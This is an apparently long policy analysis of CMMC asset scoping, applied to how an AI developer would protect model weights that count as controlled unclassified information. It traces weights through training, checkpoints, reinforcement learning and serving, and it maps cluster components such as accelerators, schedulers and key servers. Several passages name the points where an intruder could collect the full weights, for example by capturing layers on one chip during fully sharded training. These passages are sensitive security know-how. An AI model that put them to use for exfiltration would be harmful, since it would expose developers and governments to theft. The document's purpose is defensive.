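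A **virtualisation host** is a physical computer that runs several virtual machines, which behave like separate computers but share the host's processor and memory. If someone opens a CUI drawing in one virtual machine, the drawing is in the host's memory, so the host is a CUI asset even if nobody logs in to it directly.

A payroll system in another virtual machine on the same host is harder to classify. Logical separation can rely on software, so the firm could argue that the host's software separates the two, but it would have to show that data cannot pass between them through shared folders, virtual networks or the host's management tools. Many hosts also automatically move virtual machines to another host when busy. A spare host that could receive a virtual desktop with CUI on it is at best a contractor risk managed asset, and it becomes a CUI asset the first time it receives one. The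 simplest solution is to reserve certain hosts for the enclave, as the invented firm did.

A badge reader on the server-room door reads a number from an employee's card and sends it to a controller, which decides whether to unlock the door. The reader has no contact with CUI, but it protects the room where the CUI is, so it is a security protection asset. The controller is one too, and its entry records and list of valid cards are security protection data.

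The regulation complicates this answer by including physical access control in its definition of operational technology, a type of specialized asset. But the category table limits specialized assets to those that can handle CUI, and a simple badge reader can't, so the label doesn't fit, though a contractor might prefer it because the assessor would only review the plan. The requirements involved, managing physical access and keeping physical access logs, are also among the six that a contractor cannot leave unfinished and still receive conditional Level 2 status. A similar reader on the canteen door, with its own controller, would be out of scope.

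### External service providers

Many contractors pay other companies to run their computers, watch for intrusions or store their files. Such a company is an external service provider if it provides IT or cybersecurity services and has the contractor's CUI or security protection data on its systems. The contractor's obligations then depend on the type of data and on whether the service is a cloud service, meaning one that gives on-demand access over a network to a shared pool of computing resources.

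| Data on the provider's systems | Cloud provider | Other provider |
|---|---|---|
| CUI, with or without security protection data | Must meet the FedRAMP Moderate baseline or an equivalent | The contractor's assessment includes the services |
| Security protection data only | The contractor's assessment includes the services as security protection assets | The same |
| Neither | Not an external service provider | Not an external service provider |

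The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) is the government's scheme for approving cloud services and the source of the Moderate baseline. A cloud provider can satisfy the rule with a FedRAMP authorisation at the Moderate level or higher, or by meeting the equivalent requirements in the department's December 2023 memo. A provider that stores only the contractor's logs needs neither. In the ILC case, the government alleged improper cloud storage from February 2023 to October 2024, according to Legal 500.

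It can be hard to tell whether a managed service provider, a firm that runs other companies' IT, is also a cloud provider. Such a firm may administer a contractor's account with a large cloud service. If the contractor holds the licence, the Department of War does not consider the firm a cloud provider, even if the firm resold the service. If the firm buys the cloud service itself and modifies it before offering it to the contractor, the firm may be a cloud provider and may then have to meet the FedRAMP requirements.

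The department includes the outside firms that run a contractor's IT or security tools in the contractor's assessment, even if those firms never receive CUI. The firms don't need their own CMMC certificates, but a firm with many defense customers may want one to make each customer's assessment easier. The certificate must cover the services the contractor uses, at or above the level the defense contract requires.

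The contractor and a provider use a customer responsibility matrix to set out who meets each requirement. The contractor's own equipment that connects to the provider also stays in scope. Even a security centre run by the contractor's parent company can count as external if it serves several business units. A temporary administrator who works entirely with the contractor's processes, equipment and premises does not need a separate assessment. An online payroll service is usually not an external service provider.

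### What changes at Level 3

Level 3 has no contractor risk managed category. A laptop that could handle CUI is a CUI asset even if policy keeps CUI off it, and the government's assessors examine it against all 24 additional requirements. They also make a limited check of the Level 2 requirements, which a private assessor may have checked for the laptop only by reviewing documentation. They assess a security protection asset against the additional requirements relevant to its functions.

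The rules for specialized assets change even more at Level 3. At Level 2, the assessor reads about the milling machine in the security plan. At Level 3, the contractor must prepare for the machine to be assessed against all the requirements, unless it isolates the machine on a purpose-specific network with no connection to the internet or any other network. This choice comes from a requirement, reproduced by CustomsMobile, to include specialized assets in the enhanced protections or segregate them. A contractor that postpones this requirement cannot receive conditional Level 3 status. But DoD allows another device, such as a proxy that filters the machine's traffic, to meet some of the requirements on the machine's behalf. An enduring exception may also be available.

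A contractor that plans to seek Level 3 can ask the private assessor to examine these assets fully at Level 2. This costs more at first but makes it less likely that the government's assessors will later find an in-scope asset that fails a Level 2 requirement. If they do find one, they can pause the assessment for repairs, put it on hold or end it.

The Level 3 scope can be smaller than the Level 2 scope but must be entirely inside it. Suppose six of the invented firm's 18 engineers work on a missile programme that requires Level 3. The firm could give them an inner enclave with their own virtual desktops, host and file server, and apply the 24 additional requirements there. The other 24 virtual desktops would stay in the outer enclave at Level 2.

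To make this work, the firm would have to separate the outer desktops from the inner enclave. A policy against opening the missile files on those desktops would not be enough, because Level 3 has no category for machines that only a policy keeps away from CUI. If one log server served both enclaves, it would also have to meet the relevant Level 3 requirements. The firm would save much less if most of its security systems served both.

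Renting the inner enclave from a cloud provider would not remove the additional work. The provider still needs FedRAMP Moderate or an equivalent, and the contractor must show that all 24 requirements are met wherever the CUI goes. When a prime contract requires Level 3, subcontractors that handle its CUI need at least an independently assessed Level 2 status, unless the government instructs otherwise.

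### Is the risk managed category a gap?

The Department of Defense created the category when it rewrote CMMC. The department says its 2020 interim rule received about 750 public comments and led to an internal review. In November 2021 it announced a revised programme, partly to reduce barriers to compliance. A month later, the law firm Crowell singled out the new risk managed and specialized categories in *CMMC 2.0 Scoping Guidance Limits the Scope of Cybersecurity Assessments* (2021) because they could reduce the number of assets that assessors examine.

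If the invented firm had kept one office network, it could have removed the drawings from the laptops of the 370 people who don't need them and treated those laptops as contractor risk managed assets. An assessor would then normally read about the laptops in the plan instead of testing them. Without this category, if the firm could not afford to divide its network, it would have to prepare every laptop for a full assessment because 30 people use CUI.

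The objection is that a policy restrains employees but not intruders. A criminal who takes over a sales laptop with a phishing email is on the same network as the engineers' workstations and can try to reach them. The assessor may have accepted that laptop based on a document, and any check must be brief. The regulation does not define how much documentation is sufficient, and under self-assessment the company decides whether its own is.

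The department's approach to Level 3 gives the critics some support. A draft of the Level 3 guide, *CMMC Assessment Scope*, treated risk managed assets as CUI assets and called for an assessment against all the requirements. The final version reduced the Level 2 part of the assessment to a limited check but still classified them as CUI assets. The department probably did this because it does not trust policy alone to keep out the skilled and persistent attackers who are likely to want Level 3 information, though it has not given this as its reason.

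At Level 2, the category is a reasonable way to save money if the main danger is that an employee will put a drawing in the wrong place. It is much weaker against someone who breaks in through an office laptop, and defense suppliers face both dangers. A contractor that can afford to separate its office laptops should therefore do so, even though Level 2 does not require it.

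## Where model weights go during training and serving

Applying the CMMC tests to an AI developer first requires knowing which machines a model's weights reach. The developer copies the weights repeatedly during training, testing and use, so they end up on many machines.

### The size of one copy

A model with one trillion weights, also called parameters, fills 2 terabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) each. Developers often round the weights to 8 bits before running a finished model, which halves the copy to 1 terabyte. Some chips can also calculate with 4-bit weights, which halves it again.

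Training needs much more memory than running the model. For each weight, the computer calculates a gradient, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the model's error. An optimiser then uses the gradients to adjust each weight. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages based on past gradients for every parameter. In a typical arrangement, each parameter takes up 16 bytes: two for the weight, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the weight, and four for each average. The full training state of the trillion-parameter model is therefore about 16 terabytes.

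Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes racks of up to 72 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs with over 14 terabytes of memory between them, or about 194 gigabytes each. The GPUs that Meta used for its Llama 3 model in 2024 had 80 gigabytes each. The table gives the smallest number of chips that could hold the trillion-parameter model if their memory held nothing else.

| What the chips hold | Size | Chips with 80 GB | Chips with 194 GB |
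|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at 16 bits | 2 TB | 25 | 11 |
| Weights at 8 bits | 1 TB | 13 | 6 |
| Weights at 4 bits | 0.5 TB | 7 | 3 |
| Full training state | 16 TB | 200 | 83 |

One of Microsoft's racks could therefore hold seven copies of the weights at 16 bits. A thief would need even less equipment if speed did not matter. NVIDIA (2026) describes running what it calls "frontier-class" models on eight of its DGX Spark machines, each small enough for a desk. A stolen model can clearly be useful to someone without a data centre.

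### Why training takes thousands of chips

Training the largest Llama 3 model took a huge cluster because of the amount of arithmetic, not the memory required. The model has 405 billion parameters, so at 16 bytes each its training state would fit on 81 of Meta's 80-gigabyte chips. But *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and that each chip performed roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ per second. At that speed, 81 chips would have needed about 37 years. Meta used up to 16,384 chips, which would need about 67 days at the same speed per chip.

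### Dividing a model among chips

In each training step, the chips run a batch of data forward through the model's layers, work backward through them to calculate the gradients, and then update the weights. Engineers can divide this work among the chips in several ways, and large training runs combine these methods.

**Data parallelism** gives each group of chips a complete copy of the model, called a replica, and a different part of the batch. At the end of each training step, the groups combine their gradients and apply the same update, so the replicas stay identical.

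**Tensor parallelism** splits the large tables of numbers inside each layer across a group of chips. Each chip does part of the multiplication for every layer, and the chips constantly exchange partial results. Engineers usually keep the group inside one server, where the connections are fastest.

**Pipeline parallelism** divides the model by layers. The first chips might hold layers 1 to 8 and pass only their intermediate results, not their weights, to the chips that hold layers 9 to 16.

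**Fully sharded training** is a form of data parallelism that avoids storing a complete copy of the weights for every chip or group. Each chip permanently keeps only a small shard. When the chips reach a layer, they exchange their shards of it so that each briefly has the whole layer. After the calculation, they can discard everything except their own shards.

Many recent models also contain "experts", parts of a layer that the model uses only for some of its input. Engineers can put different experts on different chips.

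### What a chip keeps and what passes through it

Counting only the shards that chips store can understate the risk of theft. If the trillion-parameter model is fully sharded across 1,024 chips, each stores about 2 gigabytes of 16-bit weights, a thousandth of the total, but all 2 terabytes pass through every chip during the forward calculation. An intruder who controlled one chip or its server could save each layer as it arrived and have the whole model after a single step.

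With pipeline parallelism, a chip receives only the weights for its own stage. The table compares the methods for the same model on 1,024 chips. The combined methods use 16 pipeline stages and split each stage among eight chips, so each replica uses 128 chips and the cluster has eight replicas.

| Method | Weights a chip keeps | Weights that pass through it in a step |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism alone | 2 TB (too big to fit) | 2 TB |
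| Full sharding over all the chips | 2 GB | 2 TB |
| Pipeline and tensor parallelism | 16 GB | 16 GB |
| Pipeline and tensor parallelism, with each portion sharded across the eight replicas | 2 GB | 16 GB |

For most of its initial training at full scale, Llama 3 used the last arrangement with 128 replicas instead of eight. Each chip kept an average of about 50 megabytes of 16-bit weights and assembled about 6 gigabytes during a step, which is less than a hundredth of the model. To collect all the weights, an intruder would have needed a chip from each of the 128 positions. Meta's servers had eight GPUs each, and if each server handled one stage, as the design suggests, the right 16 of the 2,048 servers would have been enough. Breaking into 16 servers is harder than breaking into one, but probably not 16 times harder, since the servers were built alike and one scheduling system ran jobs on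 all of them.

Smaller runs may offer less of this protection. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a training run for a model called Solar Open on 60 servers with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs each. The servers were divided into six groups of ten, and each group held a complete copy of the model, fully sharded across its servers. The cluster also had three spare servers, each of which would hold no weights until it replaced a failed machine and needed that machine's shards.

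### Checkpoints

Clusters this large break down often, so engineers regularly save the training state to storage as a checkpoint. A checkpoint of the trillion-parameter model would be about 12 terabytes. It can omit the gradients, which are temporary, and the 16-bit weights, which the software can recreate from the more precise copy. A thief could reduce the amount to steal to 2 terabytes or less by leaving out the optimiser's averages and rounding the weights.

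How often engineers save a checkpoint depends on how much work they are willing to lose. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's more recent system, which normally saves one every 100 steps, at about 20 seconds per step. A 60-day run at that pace would write almost 2,600 checkpoints. For a run on 512 GPUs, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends saving every five to ten minutes to fast disks in the servers, copying the files to shared storage in the background, and keeping only the last three checkpoints. Under this scheme, the weights are on the servers' disks, on the shared storage system and in transit between them.

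The storage has to be fast because a slow save can leave the chips idle. For Llama 3, Meta had 7,500 storage servers that could together store 2 terabytes a second for long periods and 7 at peak. At the lower speed, they could have saved a 12-terabyte checkpoint in six seconds.

Engineers need to read checkpoints as well as store them. In one of Meta's later runs, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped to absurd values. The engineers traced them to a faulty server. Such an investigation would be difficult if nobody could look at individual weights.

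### Failures, spares and discarded parts

Meta counted 466 interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3's training. It had planned 47 of them, for maintenance and changes to the run, and 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused 78 percent of the unexpected ones. The cluster still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training because automatic systems usually restarted the job, and staff had to do significant repairs by hand only three times.

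Hardware has become more reliable since then, but cluster sizes have grown faster than reliability has improved. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs, compared with roughly 3.8 unexpected interruptions for Llama 3. At 100,000 GPUs, they expect a failure every 18 minutes. Stopping and restarting all the GPUs together takes up to 10 minutes at that size, so if each failure required it, useful training would fill only 44 percent of the time.

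Meta's solution divides the cluster into 10 to 20 replicas, each with thousands of GPUs and a full copy of the model and the optimiser's averages. When a GPU fails, only its replica stops. The replacement group then fetches the current weights and averages from the healthy replicas. Their servers copy this data from the GPUs into ordinary memory and send it over a separate network from the one that carries the training traffic. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, the stall fell from 10 minutes to three, raising useful training time to 80 percent.

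At one failure every 18 minutes, training the trillion-parameter model would involve 80 failures a day. If each one makes a replica reload about 12 terabytes, nearly a petabyte of training state would cross the network daily just for repairs. Meta also moves some of the optimiser's data into ordinary server memory to free space on the GPUs. Protecting only the accelerators would not cover the network transfers or the data in server memory.

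Failed parts leave the building for repair, warranty replacement or scrap. A GPU's memory loses its contents without power, so a dead GPU normally holds no weights. Disks are a bigger problem. Thirty of the interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job came from solid-state drives, and a growing number of drive failures came from a firmware bug that left the drives able to read but not write. An operator can't overwrite such a drive before disposing of it, so a drive that held a checkpoint must either have been encrypted beforehand or be destroyed.

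### Larger clusters and several sites

The largest installations now have well over 100,000 accelerators. According to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*, SpaceX's Colossus 2 system has 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and 440,000 of the newer GB300. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's gigawatt-scale Prometheus cluster as the infrastructure behind its Muse models. The cluster connects hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several buildings, and Meta plans to reach about a million, according to Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus*. A single training job may use only part of an installation.

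At this scale, a training job can be too large for one building. Salpekar and colleagues consider this inevitable above 100,000 GPUs. In their network, messages between buildings take about 30 times as long as messages within a rack, so they keep each replica of the model inside one building, or a zone of it, and exchange only gradients between buildings. Every participating building therefore holds at least one complete copy of the model.

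Microsoft wants to do the same across much longer distances. In November 2025 it announced that a dedicated fibre-optic network linked its new Fairwater data centre in Atlanta to a sister site in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles away, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*. Alistair Speirs, a Microsoft general manager, described the result in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* as "a network of sites supporting that one job". The company's reason is that no single location has enough land and power.

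It is less clear how far Microsoft has got with training across sites. Its Atlanta site had opened only the month before the 2025 announcement, and Microsoft (2026) says its first Wisconsin facility started up in April 2026 and reached full operation in June. Mark Russinovich, a chief technology officer at the company, said in the 2025 announcement that "nobody's really run into that problem yet", meaning the need to train across regions. Microsoft did not name a model that it had trained at both sites, but its capacity to do so is growing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks data centres, puts Atlanta's computing equipment at 636 megawatts and expects Wisconsin to reach 737 megawatts in February 2027.

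Light takes at least 5 or 6 milliseconds to travel 700 miles through fibre, compared with delays of up to tens of microseconds inside Llama 3's cluster. Tensor parallelism would be far too slow over that distance, so data parallelism is the natural choice, with at least one replica of the model in each state. For the trillion-parameter model with 16-bit gradients, two sites would send each other about 2 terabytes per step. At 20 seconds a step, they would need 800 gigabits a second in each direction, the same bandwidth as the connection to a single GPU inside Microsoft's sites.

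In Meta's system, a replica that falls behind can load the last state, contribute nothing to the next step and still catch up using the other replicas' gradients. A spy with one old checkpoint and a complete recording of the link that carries those gradients could, in principle, keep the stolen copy up to date. The developer would therefore have to protect the link about as carefully as the weights, even though it carries only gradients. The developer would also be unable to keep all the weights in one facility, which is what a draft security standard for AI developers would require.

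A developer could instead split the pipeline stages between two sites, so that neither had the whole model during training. This would take longer to organise and would help only if the checkpoints stayed divided too.

### Reinforcement learning

After initial training, developers improve a model through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests, and a scoring system rates the attempts. Training then adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely.

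*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* divides the machines for this work into a training cluster, a scoring cluster and a generation cluster, which runs copies of the model to produce the attempts. These copies soon become outdated, so the training cluster has to keep sending them new weights. With 50 copies of the trillion-parameter model at 16 bits, each refresh would deliver 100 terabytes. A generating copy has nothing to save, so if it fails, it can reload the weights and restart in under a minute, but this requires keeping the weights in nearby storage.

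Generation and training can run at the same time. In the latest round of MLPerf, a set of industry speed tests, Google used 640 of its TPUs for reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and the training chips spent less than 3 percent of the time waiting. To confine the weights to the training chips, Google would have had to stop the generation that kept those chips busy.

The scoring machines may also hold sensitive weights. For Llama 3, Meta built the model that rated answers by retraining a Llama 3 checkpoint, so a thief who took the rating model would have had something close to the original.

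### Evaluation and research

Meta refined Llama 3 in six rounds. In each round it trained new versions, usually chose the best version so far to generate sample answers, and averaged the weights of models from several experiments. Developing a model therefore produces many other versions of the same size, most of which the public never uses. A developer that guards only the released version would leave the others open to theft, and an early version may not yet have been trained to refuse dangerous requests.

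Most evaluation does not require direct access to weights, because a tester can send questions to a running copy of the model and read the answers. Some research does require direct access, such as retraining the model for an experiment, compressing it, or studying its internal calculations to find out why it gave an answer. Researchers could do this work on machines inside an enclave, much as engineers at a defense firm use remote desktops, but it takes far more computing power than the engineers' drawing software, and many researchers will want to work on the same model at once.

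Microsoft says training now includes evaluation and reinforcement learning, among other work, and its network lets it move these jobs to whichever site has free capacity. This makes good use of expensive chips, but it also means that the weights may end up at a site that had none a week earlier.

### Serving

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft for NIST, describes a data centre in which a gateway receives users' requests and passes each one to a suitable server. The user needs only the answer, so the weights can stay in the data centre, much as files can stay on the host machine when someone uses a remote desktop.

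Behind the gateway, each copy of the model needs more chips than it takes to hold its weights. A model writes its answer in small pieces, called tokens, and usually has to read through its weights for each one. It also stores intermediate results for every conversation in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to repeat calculations. Guo and Tomlinson consider the demands on memory even greater in serving than in training. Six chips could just hold the trillion-parameter model at 8 bits, but they would have little room left for the cache, so a developer might use eight chips or a whole rack of 72.

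Developers rarely publish how many copies they run, but a range can be estimated. If a developer used 100,000 accelerators to serve this model, it could run 12,500 copies on eight chips each, or about 1,390 on 72 chips each. Spreading each copy over more chips reduces the number of copies, but all 100,000 chips still hold weights.

Serving usually relies on tensor, pipeline or expert parallelism, so a chip can keep the same portion of a model copy for as long as the copy runs. The chip does not have to receive every layer, unlike in fully sharded training. This gives the weights only modest protection, because the other portions are in the same server or rack, and an intruder who controls that rack can collect them all.

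Developers also spread the copies across different locations to answer nearby users quickly, keep the service running if a site fails, and use chips wherever they can get them. Each site needs its own stored copy because machines restart often, and fetching a terabyte from another continent each time would be slow.

Model weights may be held at sites the developer does not own. Anthropic offers its Claude models directly and through Amazon's and Google's clouds, and has run them on Nvidia's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. A cloud provider can offer a model without holding its weights, by forwarding requests to the developer. But when the same model runs on both Amazon's and Google's chips, at least two companies besides the developer have its weights in their buildings. Several clouds also serve Meta's Llama models, but Meta has published those weights, so they are not secret.

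One site can involve several companies. QTS, a data-centre company, built the Atlanta site for Microsoft, which rents the buildings and owns the chips. Epoch AI believes OpenAI probably trains models there. If so, the security of OpenAI's weights depends on Microsoft's administrators and QTS's buildings as well as on OpenAI's own security measures.

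## Sorting the parts of an AI cluster by the CMMC tests

Holding model weights makes a machine a CUI asset only if the weights are CUI, and most weights are not.

### When weights count as CUI

A model's weights can be worth billions of dollars without being CUI. Information that a company creates for itself and keeps on its own systems falls outside the definition, even if a foreign state wants to steal it. If a developer trains a model with its own money for its own customers, the weights are a trade secret, and CMMC does not require the developer to protect them.

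A government contract can make a model's weights CUI. If the Department of War pays a developer to train a model that recognises submarines in sonar recordings, the developer creates the weights on the government's behalf. The developer must then protect them as CUI if they belong to a recognised CUI category, such as technical information with a military use.

The status of the weights is less clear when a developer retrains an existing model on CUI, such as a missile's maintenance records. The new weights are not a copy of the records, but models sometimes memorise passages and repeat them. Guo and Tomlinson point out that it can be difficult to prove that a model has not memorised sensitive information. A cautious contractor would treat the retrained weights as CUI unless the department agreed otherwise. The original weights, which the developer produced before it had the records, would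 keep their old status.

The government might also buy a copy of a commercial model to run on its own machines. Agencies have to protect companies' trade secrets, so the government might handle its copy as CUI. A contractor running this copy for the government would then have to protect it too, but the developer's original would not become CUI just because a customer had a copy.

If officials use a model only through the developer's online service, the status of its weights does not change. If they type CUI into the service, however, the servers that process it become CUI assets. The government may classify the weights of a model built for secret work. The Department of Defense excludes classified assets from CMMC, even if they also contain CUI, because other rules govern them.

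### Section 1513

Congress has begun to deal with model weights directly. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual law that sets defense policy, took effect on 18 December 2025. It directs the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), covers any AI system the department acquires and "all associated components" of its development and deployment. These are source code, numerical parameters "including model weights", details of the methods and algorithms, the data used in development, and the software for evaluating the system's trustworthiness. The resulting rules will bind companies that develop, deploy, store or host such systems under an agreement with the department.

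The section protects weights by naming them explicitly, not by making them CUI, so it can apply to weights that a company developed for itself, but only if the department acquires the system. The law is less clear about a model that the department uses only online, because it does not define "acquired", and the department would be buying access to the weights without receiving them. Congress probably had online services in mind, since the section covers companies that host AI. If so, the rules could apply at every site where the developer runs the model for the department.

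The framework must make security proportional to the harm that theft or tampering could do, and give priority to the most capable systems. The strictest requirements for these systems must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, which include the government's intelligence, military command and weapons systems. That is well beyond the 110 requirements of CMMC Level 2. Congress still wants the department to extend its existing frameworks as far as feasible, and names CMMC as one of them. The department must then amend its procurement rules, or take similar action, and fit the requirements to each company's task. It must also weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

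The section sets a deadline only for a progress update, which the department had to give the congressional defense committees by 16 June 2026. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that the framework itself has no deadline and that CMMC took years to complete. About six years passed between CMMC's announcement and its first phase.

The department does not appear to have published a framework or proposed any contract rules under section 1513. It was not required to publish the June update. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, expect that Congress may have to press the department to weigh costs and benefits seriously, because Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy memo of 9 January put speed first. In July the department also suspended much of CMMC, the programme it is supposed to extend. A companion provision, described in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, requires a report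 by 31 August 2026 on how the department secures its AI. Three weeks before that date, the Washington Examiner commentary *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* said Congress was still waiting for the report.

The 2027 act could still change section 1513, but the main proposals concern other matters. The Senate Armed Services Committee lists security standards for AI agents, grants to help small firms pay for CMMC Level 2 certification, and a plan for private data centres on military bases. Its list of cyber and AI provisions does not mention section 1513. A House Armed Services subcommittee text includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. A separate Senate bill is closer to the subject because it counts the theft of model weights, and unauthorised access to them, as incidents.

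By early November 2026, the House had passed its version of the 2027 act. The Senate had not begun debating its own, after a vote to proceed failed 50–46 in July, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that work on a negotiated final text has begun.

### NIST's map of an AI data centre

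If the department does extend CMMC to weights, developers will have to sort their clusters into its asset categories. Suppose a contract treats the weights of the trillion-parameter model as CUI. The developer could start from the map in Guo and Tomlinson's draft, NIST Special Publication 800-239, which adapts NIST's earlier model of supercomputers and divides an AI data centre into four zones:

- The **computing zone** contains the accelerators, their servers and the fast networks between them.
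- The **data storage zone** holds training data, checkpoints and finished models.
- The **access zone** connects the data centre to users, administrators and outside sources of data.
- The **management zone** contains the systems that configure, schedule and monitor everything else.

The draft covers only this computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, buildings, power and cooling controls, supply chain and staff to a related NIST project. Guo and Tomlinson discuss insiders and compromised suppliers as threats, but their map omits the guards, electricians and cleaners who can walk up to a server. A CMMC assessment would have to cover more than the map does, because people and buildings can also be assets.

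NIST's computer security staff and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation wrote the draft together, in response to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for standards for high-security AI data centres. Public comments closed on 25 September 2026, so a final version probably won't come soon. Companies outside government would follow it voluntarily, but the law firm Wiley expects that parts of the final version may become contract requirements, as earlier NIST publications have (*A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, 2026).

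NIST is also developing control overlays for AI systems, which it proposed in August 2025. An overlay selects security measures from NIST's general catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. The proposed overlays cover several uses, including generative AI, AI agents and the work of AI developers. The one for developers would be most relevant to weights. NIST already has an overlay for supercomputers, which Guo and Tomlinson intend to use in writing security guidelines for AI data centres. In July 2026 they said such data centres still lacked established standards, so for now an assessor would have to apply CMMC's general tests.

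### Accelerators, servers and switches

An accelerator is a CUI asset on all three grounds. It stores its shard of the weights in memory, processes the shard whenever it multiplies by those weights, and in fully sharded training transmits the shard to other chips. The shard disappears when the power goes off, but that doesn't change the classification, just as it doesn't for a workstation with a drawing open.

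A commercial accelerator is hard to secure, but it is not a specialized asset, because that category is limited to listed types of equipment and commercial accelerators are not among them. Accelerators cannot run ordinary anti-malware software, and Guo and Tomlinson say the hardware, firmware and drivers involved often lack sufficient monitoring. A developer might prefer to classify its accelerators as specialized assets because a Level 2 assessor would only read about them in the security plan. The same chip could qualify if the government owned or leased it, since government equipment is on the list, but the developer would still have to show that it could not fully secure the chip.

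Each server also has ordinary processors, which usually read the weights from storage into their own memory and then pass them to the accelerators. Its network cards move weights to and from other servers. Many clusters use remote direct memory access, which lets a card read or write another machine's memory without involving that machine's operating system. This saves time, but security software on the operating system may not notice the transfer. The developer would probably list the whole server as one CUI asset, which is reasonable if the assessor also examines what runs below the operating system. Guo and Tomlinson warn that the built-in software of network cards, accelerators and storage controllers has high privileges and can survive a complete reinstallation.

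The switches inside the cluster carry weights between servers and storage, so they are CUI assets too. Encrypting the traffic would not take them out of scope, because the department's exception for company network equipment is meant for equipment outside an enclave.

Many clusters also run unrelated jobs, and a server that runs a public model today may load the protected weights tomorrow. Until then it is at best a contractor risk managed asset, like the spare virtualisation host described earlier. The server can also leak weights after the job ends. Guo and Tomlinson note that the next customer may be able to read what is left in an accelerator's memory if the operator does not clear it properly. The developer could reserve some servers for the protected model, but then it could not assign each job to whichever chip is idle.

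### Checkpoints and training data

Checkpoint storage is plainly a CUI asset, and here too encryption doesn't change the category. Keeping other storage out of scope is harder. Guo and Tomlinson describe AI data centres as using several layers of storage, from fast disks inside the servers to cheap object storage. If one storage system holds both checkpoints and raw training data, the whole system is in scope.

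The developer can keep the raw data on separate servers. The accelerator servers must still connect to them to read the data, but the developer can block writing. If the block works, weights cannot be saved on the data servers, and the developer has a good case for leaving those servers out of scope. This assumes that the training data is not itself CUI.

### The gateway and the researchers' laptops

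The gateway that receives customers' requests does not need to hold weights, but it is still a security protection asset because it controls who may use the model, limits how much each customer can ask, filters requests and keeps logs. Some developers put gateways inside the computing zone to serve AI agents that run there, but these would fall in the same category.

Data transfer servers, which move large files in and out of the data centre, are harder to keep away from weights. A server that sends checkpoints to another site is a CUI asset. If a server only brings in training data and policy forbids sending weights through it, it could be a contractor risk managed asset, but policy would be a poor safeguard because the server is built to move large amounts of data quickly.

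Researchers often control jobs by typing commands to the cluster from a laptop. The usual tools for this can also copy files, so a researcher could download a shard of the model. The laptop is therefore at best a contractor risk managed asset. It becomes a CUI asset once it holds any of the protected weights, even if its disk is too small for the full model, because the CMMC test has no minimum size. To keep the laptop out of scope, the developer would have to give researchers remote desktops with the same restrictions as the machining firm's. These would be somewhat less convenient but would not reduce the computing power available to researchers.

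### Schedulers, controllers and keys

The job scheduler decides which servers run which programs. It is better classified as a security protection asset than as a contractor risk managed asset, because it enforces the rules about who may run jobs and often stores the passwords that jobs need. An intruder who controls it may be able to run a copying program on any server in the cluster. A developer might mistakenly call it a contractor risk managed asset because it can tell a server to load a checkpoint without receiving any weights itself.

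Most servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart the machine, update its built-in software and change how it starts, even when the operating system is not running. Guo and Tomlinson report several kinds of weakness in these controllers, including some that let an attacker take full control remotely and then move on to the server. The controller does not normally handle weights, but it is part of a machine that does, so it is simplest to assess the two together. The separate network that connects the controllers, and the systems that issue commands over it, are security protection assets.

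A key server, which holds the keys that decrypt checkpoints, is a security protection asset. Its keys need at least as much care as the passwords that CMMC lists as security protection data. Monitoring systems are also security protection assets unless they collect weights. They can do so by accident, because diagnostic software may save the contents of memory to a file when a program crashes. If the file includes weights, the system that stores it becomes a CUI asset.

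AI agents may belong on the list too. Guo and Tomlinson count them among potential insiders because they can act on their own. CMMC's definition of an asset includes software, so an agent that can start jobs or change permissions should appear in the inventory. The developer should also restrict the agent's access as it would an administrator's.

### The building and the cloud landlord

The systems that control power and cooling do not handle weights, so they are out of scope if the developer puts them on a separate network. An attacker who shut off the cooling could stop the whole cluster, but CMMC protects the secrecy of CUI, and a shutdown doesn't reveal anything. If the cooling controllers share a network with the servers' management controllers, they are no longer separate and could give an attacker a route to the servers.

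Whether a landlord is in scope depends on what it provides. A company that supplies only the building, electricity and guards has no weights on its own systems. The building is still a security protection asset, since the Department of Defense gives shared data centres as an example, and the landlord's door records are useful to an intruder. A company that rents out the accelerators as a cloud service has weights on its own equipment, so it must meet the FedRAMP Moderate baseline or an equivalent. If OpenAI trains models at the Atlanta site described earlier, QTS would be the building's landlord and Microsoft the cloud provider.

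### One shard of a thousand

A developer might argue that no accelerator in a large cluster holds CUI, because each has only a small part of the model. A thief who took a single 2-gigabyte shard of the trillion-parameter model could not run the model, because the shard would contain only 0.1 percent of the weights, probably from the middle of a calculation.

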